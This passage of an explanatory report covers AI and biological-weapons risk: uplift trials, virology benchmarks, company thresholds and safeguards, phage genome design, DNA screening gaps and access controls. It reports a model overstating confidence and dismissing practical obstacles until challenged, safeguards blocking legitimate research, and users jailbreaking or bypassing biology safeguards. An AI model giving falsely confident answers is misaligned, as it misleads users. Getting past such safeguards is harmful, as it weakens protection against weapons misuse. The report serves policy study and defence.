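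Other biological tasks were defensive. Agencies developing AI trained on biological or chemical data were to support its use for biosecurity, including better synthesis screening and checks on orders to cloud laboratories. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data. These tasks had deadlines of at least 180 days, so they fell to the next administration.

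The table lists the order's biological tasks and where each stood on 20 January 2025.

| Task and section | Deadline | Delivered | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers (4.2) | 28 January 2024 | Compulsory pilot survey; proposed rule for quarterly reports | Final rule; separate survey on biological models |
| National Academies study (4.4(a)(ii)) | Contract by 27 February 2024 | Study commissioned | Published report, which came later in 2025 |
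| Homeland Security report on CBRN threats (4.4(a)(i)) | 27 April 2024 | Report finished in April and published in June | Action on its non-binding recommendations |
| Framework for synthesis screening (4.4(b)(i)) | 27 April 2024 | Framework published on 29 April and revised in September | Stricter screening rules, due in October 2026 |
| Technical work with DNA suppliers (4.4(b)(ii)) | Start by 27 April 2024 | Workshops, a draft guide and test sequences | Final technical materials |
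| Red-teaming guidelines and benchmarks (4.1(a)) | 26 July 2024 | Two public drafts of misuse guidance | Final guidance, including the biological appendix |
| Energy Department evaluation tools (4.1(b)) | Plan by 26 July 2024 | Plans to assess models on the department's supercomputers | Continuing development, subject to funding |
| Report on open-weight models (4.6) | 26 July 2024 | Report published on 30 July | The monitoring capacity it recommended |
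| Security reviews of federal data (4.7) | Guidelines by 26 July 2024; agency reviews 180 days later | No agency reviews due yet on this timetable | Agency reviews, due by 22 January 2025 |
| National security memorandum (4.8) | Proposal by 26 July 2024 | Memorandum signed on 24 October | Its biological tasks, due from April 2025 |
| Purchasing condition on research funds (4.4(b)(iii)) | 26 October 2024 | Energy Department condition, from November | NIH condition, which began in April 2025 |
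| Stress tests of DNA screening (4.4(b)(iv)) | Method by 26 October 2024 | Nothing | The method and the annual reports |

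## Early trials, expert-level scores and company safeguards

The AI Safety Institute's tests did not show whether a chatbot helps people more than the internet does. RAND and OpenAI had each published a trial on that question in January 2024, in which participants wrote plans for attacks. The chatbots in those trials are long out of date, but companies have since reused much of the design in their own tests, which share some of its weaknesses.

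### The RAND trial

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of experts play terrorists. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), each team received a realistic scenario and planned a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. The 45 participants worked in teams of three over seven weeks, for no more than 80 hours each. Unlike real attackers, they could not use printed sources or the dark web.

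Judges scored each plan on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility. Plans from teams with a chatbot scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the others, according to AI CERTs. The p-value was 0.64, so if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower.

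DailyAI reported that no team came up with a workable plan. RAND concluded that the chatbots of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

### The OpenAI trial

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, a random half used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

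The contractor Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each task involved a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants had up to five hours and typically finished in about three. A virologist at Gryphon scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy (whether they included all the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the necessary detail). The virologist did not know who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

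Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4 didn't save participants time, and those who had it rated the tasks about as difficult as those who didn't.

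Experts seemed to gain more than students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, and some of them spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its refusals. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of expertise and safeguards. The gains in completeness may also be partly a matter of style, because chatbots write long answers, while someone searching the web may not write down every detail they find.

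OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Since bioterrorism is still rare, the company thought the main obstacle was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise than information. 1a3orn had made a similar argument three months earlier.

### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

A "not significant" result is one that luck could plausibly explain. The real effect may still be larger than zero, and small trials miss many real effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot doubles the share of people who can complete a task, from 10% to 20%. In a trial with 25 people in each group, as in OpenAI's, you would expect two or three successes without the chatbot and five with it. That gap could easily be luck, and at the usual 5% cut-off the trial would miss the doubling about three times in four. Detecting it four times in five would take more than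 150 people in each group.

OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It also used a stricter cut-off for significance, as researchers commonly do when they make many comparisons, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm. If OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, it would not have needed the stricter cut-off, and the gain would have been significant. This is only a hint that the effect was real, because picking out that comparison after seeing the results would be bad practice. But OpenAI rightly pointed out that the usual statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while missing the danger is the worse mistake in a test that is supposed to give early warning of it.

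The judges in RAND's trial scored plans, and 45 people in teams of three would produce only about 15 of them, so one unusually good or bad team could shift the average. According to AI CERTs, the highest score went to a team that specialised in jailbreaking. Skilled users may be able to get much more out of a chatbot than the other teams did, or this team may just have been strong.

The two trials are still useful evidence. If the chatbots of 2023 had made it dramatically easier to plan an attack, at least one trial would probably have detected the effect, though neither could distinguish a modest effect from none.

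### The sceptical reading

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it did not support the popular concern. They listed four published exercises with chatbots: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and one by Anthropic. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but had not published the number of participants or made clear whether the result was significant. Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four exercises, so the results were less independent than they might seem.

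Peppin and colleagues also argued that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for the later stages. They knew of no experiment testing whether better information from a chatbot makes those stages more likely to succeed, and they wanted researchers to study every stage. They also wanted more attention given to models built specifically for biology.

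The argument about later stages is strong, because both trials had tested only planning. But the trials were too small to support the review's conclusion that current chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral, companies that develop AI models, so this side of the debate had commercial interests too. They still wrote that dismissing future danger "would be irresponsible".

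The main reply to the sceptics was that the evidence was going out of date. OpenAI's trial had used a 2023 version of GPT-4. By the time the review came out, OpenAI had reported that its newer model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still thought beginners would fail because they lacked hands-on skill. Mouton had also warned, in remarks that DailyAI quoted, that later chatbots might close the knowledge gap that the 2023 ones could not.

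### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The experts averaged 22.1%, the figure Anthropic uses as its benchmark.

The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and they exclude explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions in the full test, 172 require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for a more recent AI model. Troubleshooting matters because Sandbrink expected chatbots to help with it, while Ouagrham-Gormley expected written instructions to fail there. A model that can work out why an experiment went wrong can give beginners some of the help they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague.

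The test can't directly measure how well someone does laboratory work, because virologists who get nearly four out of five of its questions wrong still do successful experiments. The averages for experts and models also come from different sets of questions, since each expert answered only those that matched their expertise, while a model answers them all. This probably favours the experts, which makes the models' lead more impressive.

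A written test also leaves out what the user has to do in a laboratory. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. In trials published in 2026, independent researchers tested beginners in real laboratories.

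Scores have continued to rise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September. Anthropic considers a score notable if it matches or exceeds the experts' average. Its leading models now score more than twice that average, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

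Small differences between models' scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The Beam report includes a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons.

### Stricter protections in 2025

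Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The *System card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, covers several kinds of biological test, including written questions, work with experts and an uplift trial. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to need those protections.

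According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people in the trial had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

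These groups were less than half the size of OpenAI's, so the trial was even less likely to prove a modest effect. RAND and OpenAI had asked whether they could show that a chatbot helped, but Anthropic asked whether it could rule out dangerous help. A small sample often can't do either. That uncertainty had sounded reassuring in 2024, but under Anthropic's policy it was a reason for more protection, even without proof that the chatbot helped.

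OpenAI took a similar approach. That June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the "High" risk level in its safety policy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it did not think it was acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were enough.

OpenAI then gave the "High" classification in biology to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and run code for a user. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI saw a risk that the product could meaningfully help beginners do biological harm. The classification did not mean that OpenAI had shown this happening.

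Few companies were running trials with people. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, listed Anthropic's trial but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The institute presumably counted only trials of recent models, since OpenAI had published one the year before.

### Anthropic's thresholds and trials in 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

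Anthropic is not certain that its recent models meet CB-1, but treats them as though they do. In September 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2. Much of the evidence for such decisions now comes from people working with the models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included two biological uplift trials. In the virology trial, people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, versus 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those with Opus 4.6. Either newer models are not always more helpful, or the trial was too small to rank similar models. In the other trial, no plan both received a lot of help from the model and had a good chance of success.

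Experts used Mythos 5.1 to develop attack scenarios and then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Of the three chemists, two compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. Disagreement this wide makes the median from a small panel a rough guide at best.

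The model's mistakes are more informative. It gave guesses as figures and got quantities wrong by a factor of about ten. Until users challenged it, it also assured them that practical obstacles would not be a problem. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and the others tended to carry them forward. Ouagrham-Gormley had predicted that beginners would have this problem, and it persisted in a model far more capable than GPT-4. However, the testers used a version without safeguards, in which these faults may be worse.

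A separate exercise, by contrast, suggests that chatbots can help people who already have some training. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled at using chatbots, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

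The task was defensive, but it tested whether scientists could use AI to work in an unfamiliar field, as Crook had worried in 2023. The results suggest that they can, at least on paper. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model. No team tried to do it without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the result was due to AI.

Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise on a larger scale for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 worked on one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the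 submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.

Fifteen eight-hour days come to 120 hours, which would make the work 7.5 times faster with the model. This figure depends on the graders' guess about how long the work would take without the model, since nobody did it that way. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

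### Safeguards and their costs

The companies train their models to handle dangerous requests safely, and they use separate automated systems to detect and block such requests as they arrive. Staff investigate signs of misuse, and bounty programmes pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Security measures are also meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, because a thief could run the model without most of these protections.

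Automated systems also block legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had been switching users to a less capable model when they asked about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these switches by about 85% in testing. Users should now see them much less often when they ask about symptoms or laboratory results. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards still block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

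Such a block makes sense for an anonymous user but hinders a vaccine researcher, so Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. OpenAI has also promised to expand "trusted access" for qualified people working on biological defence.

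These arrangements resemble the customer checks that DNA suppliers make. Like those checks, they do little to stop a trusted scientist with bad intentions.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, including measures to keep out people in certain parts of the world. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. They may have wanted a better research tool. Even so, the case shows that the safeguards could be bypassed by people with scientific training, who are the most able to use the answers.

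### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic defined the CB-2 threshold, chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its models had not reached the threshold. It can also change the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, includes a section on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in making these decisions, because stricter safeguards can drive away paying customers.

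Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have shown that it had. He said the company gathered a lot of data and then decided by "vibes", though he thought its decisions were usually good. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His complaint about the unclear threshold is fair, because Anthropic explained its September decision by citing faults such as weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and readers cannot tell how much the model would have to improve to reach CB-2.

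Some evidence suggests that companies do not always grade themselves generously. Anthropic applies the CB-1 protections without being sure they are necessary. It restricted access to dual-use biology on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it had decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. It also reports results that cast doubt on its own tests. For example, it plans to drop an automated test related to DNA screening because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work.

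Outside organisations also do some of the testing and grading. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 trial, and SecureBio helped write several of the automated tests. This makes it harder for a company to misreport a score, but the company still decides how to interpret it.

The companies have good reasons for keeping some of the material secret. OpenAI withheld most of its 2024 tasks and the scoring rubric because a rubric for a weapons question is close to a model answer. It limited the number of participants partly because more people learn about biological threats with each new trial. It also ran background checks on all participants and had them sign confidentiality agreements.

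These reasons do not apply to the number of participants, the comparison group's results, the margin of error or the score that would trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI published its sample sizes, average gains and statistical methods in 2024 while withholding the dangerous material, so other companies could do the same. Anthropic did not do so for Claude 3, so Peppin and colleagues wrote "not specified" in their table.

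Publishing the statistics would still not let outsiders judge whether the tasks were realistic or the grading was fair. An independent reviewer with a security clearance would have to see the tasks and the answers. The AI Safety Institute had some of this access from 2024, but only through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring the developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

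## AI tools that design biological molecules and genomes

Chatbot trials leave out software that designs proteins or whole genomes. Biden's order commissioned a National Academies study of such tools, and the study came out in March 2025, less than two months after Trump revoked the order. The Defense Department sponsored the study, according to the official announcement, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025).

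### What the committee thought the tools could do

The National Academies committee asked what design tools add to a biologist's existing abilities. It considered three kinds of misuse: designing toxins, making existing pathogens more virulent, and designing a new virus.

The tools were most advanced at designing toxins. A toxin can be a single protein, and the committee concluded that existing tools could design new toxins and redesign known ones. It expected any harm to be local, which makes sense because a toxin can't reproduce or spread from person to person. But local harm can be serious, as it was in Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack. The committee also warned that designed toxins might get past the screening of DNA orders.

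Making an existing pathogen more virulent, or better at causing severe disease, was much harder. The committee thought the tools might be able to model a few specific features linked to virulence. But virulence depends on networks of interactions and on evolutionary pressures, and there was too little data for a model to learn how these combine.

In early 2025, the tools worked best for the kinds of misuse that could do the least damage. None could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data suitable for training one that could. It said that developments leading to this ability would be the most significant way for AI to add to the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

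The committee judged only what the tools could do. It referred readers to a 2018 framework for assessing the overall risk, which also considers how well the result would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what defenders could do about it.

Someone still has to build and test each design, which is harder for some designs than others. The National Academies committee noted that making a single protein is much easier than making something as complex as a virus. The need to build and test designs therefore protects least against toxins, which are also what the tools design best.

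### Working viruses that infect bacteria

The conclusion about new viruses was out of date within six months, at least for viruses that infect bacteria, known as bacteriophages or phages. In September 2025 researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a paper describing complete phage genomes they had written with Evo 2 and its predecessor, and *Science* published it in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team made 285 of the designs, and 16 of them produced phages that reproduced and killed *E. coli* bacteria.

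The aim was to treat drug-resistant infections, which kill more than 35,000 Americans in an average year, according to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. Phages can kill drug-resistant bacteria, but the bacteria can also become resistant to a phage. A mixture of the new phages overcame *E. coli* that had become resistant to a natural one. Brian Hie, who led the work, explains in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that bacteria would find it harder to resist several genetically distinct phages at once.

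The committee had said that no available tool could design a novel virus, which is no longer true for phages. It had also said that no suitable training data were known to exist, but the models in this experiment were trained on the genomes of more than 2 million phages. One of these models, Evo 2, was already available when the committee's report came out, having been announced a month earlier, but experts had to do further work to find out what it could do.

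How well the committee's statement has held up depends on what "from scratch" means. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new phages are more than 90% similar to known ones. On a strict reading, the researchers produced variations on a natural virus, and the statement still holds. But some of the phages carried new genes or parts from distantly related viruses, according to The Next Web's *‘The governance does not exist’*.

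The committee's point about building and testing has held up better. The designs that the team made had already been selected from roughly 700,000 candidates, but only about one in 18 worked, and nobody could tell from computer analysis alone which ones would.

The experiment shows very little about human pathogens. The natural phage the team started from has fewer than 6,000 pairs of DNA letters, and Tom Ellis of Imperial College London called its genome "literally the smallest and easiest genome to make". He thinks the threat is "very overblown" compared with that from altered versions of existing pathogens. Researchers can also see fairly easily whether a phage works, because it kills bacteria in a dish. The experiment did not test whether AI can predict if a virus would spread between people or make them seriously ill.

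Ellis's point about size may not hold for long, since Hie is already looking at longer and more complex genomes. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Pappas that researchers don't have a good sense of how long it would take for early signs of an ability to design viruses to become the full ability. It could take six months or a year, or neither.

Alongside the paper, *Science* published a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University. They argue that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but don't yet have the means to govern this ability. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they think that generating genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants "should not be pursued". That would still allow research on phages, and presumably on the harmless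 viruses used in gene therapy, if there were agreement on which viruses are harmless.

### Watching data for early warnings

The committee expected its conclusions to become outdated, so it recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which officials use each development to decide what to look for next. For example, if researchers found clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence.

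The strategy relies heavily on data. Models need data to train on, and biological data usually take a lot of laboratory work to collect, so a large new dataset of the right kind could reveal a coming ability before anyone had trained a model. Biden's order used training compute as its early sign, with a special threshold for biological models. Data are probably a better guide for specialised tools, because what these tools can do depends so much on what they were trained on.

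*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, praises the idea as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. One advantage is that it burdens researchers very little until something worrying happens. The phage result is a good practical test of the approach because one of the committee's examples nearly describes it. In that example, officials should assess the risk for bioweapons if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (one that can reproduce).

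Sixteen new viruses reproduced, but it is unclear whether this meets the condition. With a success rate of one in 18, the results were not very predictable, and the example leaves open whether a virus that infects bacteria counts. The committee wanted the strategy to include thresholds but did not set them. Without thresholds, officials who preferred to wait could always argue that the condition had not yet been met.

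Watching for new data also gives no warning when the data are already public. Millions of phage genomes were available long before anyone had shown that a model could use them to write a working one. Berke adds that researchers do not know how training data affect what a model can do. A model might need data about a particular dangerous virus to design a similar one, or a general collection of viral genomes might be enough. The second case would be much harder to guard against, because there would be no obviously dangerous data set to watch.

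The committee also wanted the government to create more biological data for AI. It recommended large, well-organised public collections and called federal databases "strategic assets". This is compatible with treating data as a warning sign, but only if somebody decides which data are too dangerous to publish. No monitoring system can make lawmakers act, and Berke also told Pappas that American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they do.

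### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

The committee's warning about toxins and DNA screening proved correct. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that screening software had missed some toxins and viral proteins that AI had redesigned (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). Vendors patched the software, and the patched versions flagged risky designs better, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

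A sequence that the screening software misses is dangerous only if the redesigned protein still does what the original did. The software can't determine that, and the design tool can't do so with certainty. The results are therefore evidence of a gap in screening, but they don't show that someone could have used it to obtain a working weapon.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the researchers, describes in a follow-up paper how four patched tools handled short stretches of AI-redesigned sequences (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*, 2026). Two reliably detected stretches as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, which exceeded the standard in the 2024 federal framework. The other two did better after an upgrade.

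This is mostly good news, because it shows that vendors can repair a weakness once somebody has found it. But half of the tools needed more work after the first round of patches, and a patch helps only the suppliers that install it. The tests also covered only the software, and a real order might still fail the supplier's check on the customer.

Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other approaches to screening. EBRC and the health department had already favoured screening by function, but the National Academies committee found that this is difficult for a new design unless the supplier knows what the customer wants it for. The committee suggested that suppliers might need "know your order" guidance alongside their existing customer checks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has developed a standard way to attach information about intended function to AI-generated sequences, according to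 Yassif, who works on biosecurity there. That should help suppliers with honest customers, but it won't help much with dishonest ones unless the supplier also checks who they are.

Edward You, who represented the FBI when the health department wrote its 2010 screening guidance, thinks officials have neglected customers' intent. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that officials needed to know what people were ordering and why, but they had more expertise on the orders and did much less about intent. If he were starting again, he would invite people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

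### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

Other proposals would act before anyone has a design to order. The simplest is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model did poorly when they tested it on proteins from human viruses. So the exclusion worked, at least for the model as they released it.

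Inglesby and Hanke call this safeguard "commendable" and want other developers to exclude sensitive viral sequences too. But they warn that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. According to Kovac, they consider how easy that would be, and how much of the missing ability it would restore, to be open questions. Evo 2 is free to download, so its developers can't prevent people from trying.

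The National Academies committee warned that excluding data might also make a model worse at useful tasks such as designing vaccines. This tradeoff is hard to avoid. Evo 2's poor performance on human viruses, for example, makes it both safer and less useful for vaccine design. Its developers excluded the data voluntarily, and the next developer may decide that the medical benefits of including it outweigh the risk.

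### Restricting access to data

Governments could control who gets the most dangerous data instead of asking every developer to leave it out. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of access, modelled on the biosafety levels that determine which laboratories can handle Ebola. The upper levels would restrict data that could teach a model how to make a virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and treatment. These controls would need to be in place before the data become generally available, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

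The data proposal would fit well with the "if-then" strategy. Its authors include Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, as well as Inglesby, Hanke and Oliver Crook, the Oxford researcher who worried in 2023 about scientists moving into unfamiliar fields. Because of this overlap, the commentary in *Science* and the data proposal are not really independent endorsements of the same idea. The proposal also depends on the relationship between data and ability, which Berke says nobody understands yet. If a model can learn dangerous things from ordinary viral genomes, restricting a few special data sets won't achieve much.

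The main worry is how data controls would work in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) broadly welcomes the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the early days of the pandemic, when researchers needed data on a new and dangerous virus as quickly as possible. The National Academies committee hopes that AI will soon let scientists anywhere in the world start designing treatments from a viral sequence alone, but they can do that only if somebody shares the sequence. Any system that restricts data would need a rule for releasing it in an emergency, and probably a list of people who had already passed the checks.

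### Restricting access to tools

Developers can also keep a capable tool on their own servers and decide who may use it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes how this could work, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. NTI gives the example of software that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers could use it to prepare for an outbreak, but someone else could use it to help design a more harmful variant. Managed access would keep the tool available to the vaccine developers and let its owner see how people use it.

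The vaccine coalition CEPI is planning managed access of this kind for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform that will combine data and AI tools. Its users will include researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, so it should be a hard test of whether the checks can be both careful and quick.

In an early attempt at restriction, Google DeepMind planned to stop people from using the online version of AlphaFold 3 to design certain viral sequences. As a result, expert researchers who wanted to develop an mpox vaccine could not use it at first, and it took them several weeks to get permission. The National Academies committee cited the case as an example of how security features can delay legitimate work.

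Critics of managed access can fairly cite the weeks that vaccine researchers lost to the AlphaFold 3 restriction. But that restriction applied to the subject regardless of who was asking, whereas NTI wants to check the user. The researchers might have lost no time if they had already had approved accounts, so the delay is an argument for approving people before an emergency.

A bigger difficulty is that universities develop many of these tools. A laboratory that releases its model openly gets credit and spends little on it afterwards. If it offers managed access instead, it has to run the servers and vet users for years, and hiring committees may not value the effort. Funders could pay for this if someone persuaded them to.

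Hie made Evo 2 freely available, which he says is essential for getting results quickly. He accepts that people with bad intentions could use modified versions, but he considers existing pathogens the greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce. He also argues that tools like Evo 2 give people an advantage against natural pandemics. This defence is reasonable for Evo 2, which performs poorly with human viruses, but it would be much weaker for a later model that performed well with them.

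BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses*, an opinion article, also argues that such research must take place in the open. Scientists can publish what they did and let others examine it without giving everyone a copy of the model, but outsiders then can't easily repeat the work or build on it, which is a real loss.

Federal policy currently leaves these choices to developers. The high-risk research policy of July 2026 applies to scientists who plan to turn a computer design into a dangerous agent. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, is involved. The new DNA screening rules place duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools.

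Few people in this debate expect one measure to be enough. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single intervention can close all the gaps, and recommends adaptive screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and anywhere else a digital design could become physical material.

### Vaccines, treatments and detection

The order had also asked how AI could reduce biological risks, and the committee was fairly optimistic that it could. Its best evidence came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers published the structure of the virus's spike protein, the part most vaccines target, six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence became available. According to the committee, AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours.

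Vaccine developers in 2020 were also lucky because years of laboratory work on a related virus, MERS, had already shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Such work might not exist for an unfamiliar virus, and the committee expects AI to help by proposing many ways to stabilise a protein. It expects similar gains with antibodies. Early in the pandemic, scientists had to find people who had recovered and isolate antibodies from their blood cells, but design tools may eventually let them skip that step.

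The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design has already used computational methods to design a vaccine, SKYCovione, which won emergency approval for COVID-19. The committee describes it as the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase III trial, the large final test before approval.

An antibody is a protein, so a design for one is far easier to turn into a physical product than a design for a virus, which helps defenders. But a treatment also has to be safe and effective in people, and then manufacturers have to produce it in huge quantities. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and design took only a small part of that time. AI could cut weeks or months from the start of the process without changing the rest very much.

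The committee therefore recommended that the government form a partnership with industry before an emergency. It would be modelled partly on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The partnership would give researchers access to AI tools and computing power, and the government could activate it quickly when an outbreak began.

AI can also help detect outbreaks sooner. HealthMap, a system that searches news and other public sources for signs of disease, picked up early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The committee thought that AI could soon monitor genetic data continuously and flag unusual patterns, if health agencies collected enough data. Britain's health security agency runs a programme called mSCAPE, which analyses the genetic material in samples to detect and track emerging pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses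 are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that scientists using this approach don't have to know in advance which pathogen they are looking for. The approach could therefore detect a new virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or design software.

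## Trials of novices with and without chatbots

Someone who starts with a design tool or a chatbot eventually has to do laboratory work. The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 scored only written plans, and the Virology Capabilities Test scores only written answers. In February 2026 researchers published two more studies that compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet. Chatbots made no clear difference to how many people finished the laboratory work, but they made a large difference on written and computer-based tasks. Both studies used much the same chatbots, from mid-2025.

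### Eight weeks in a laboratory

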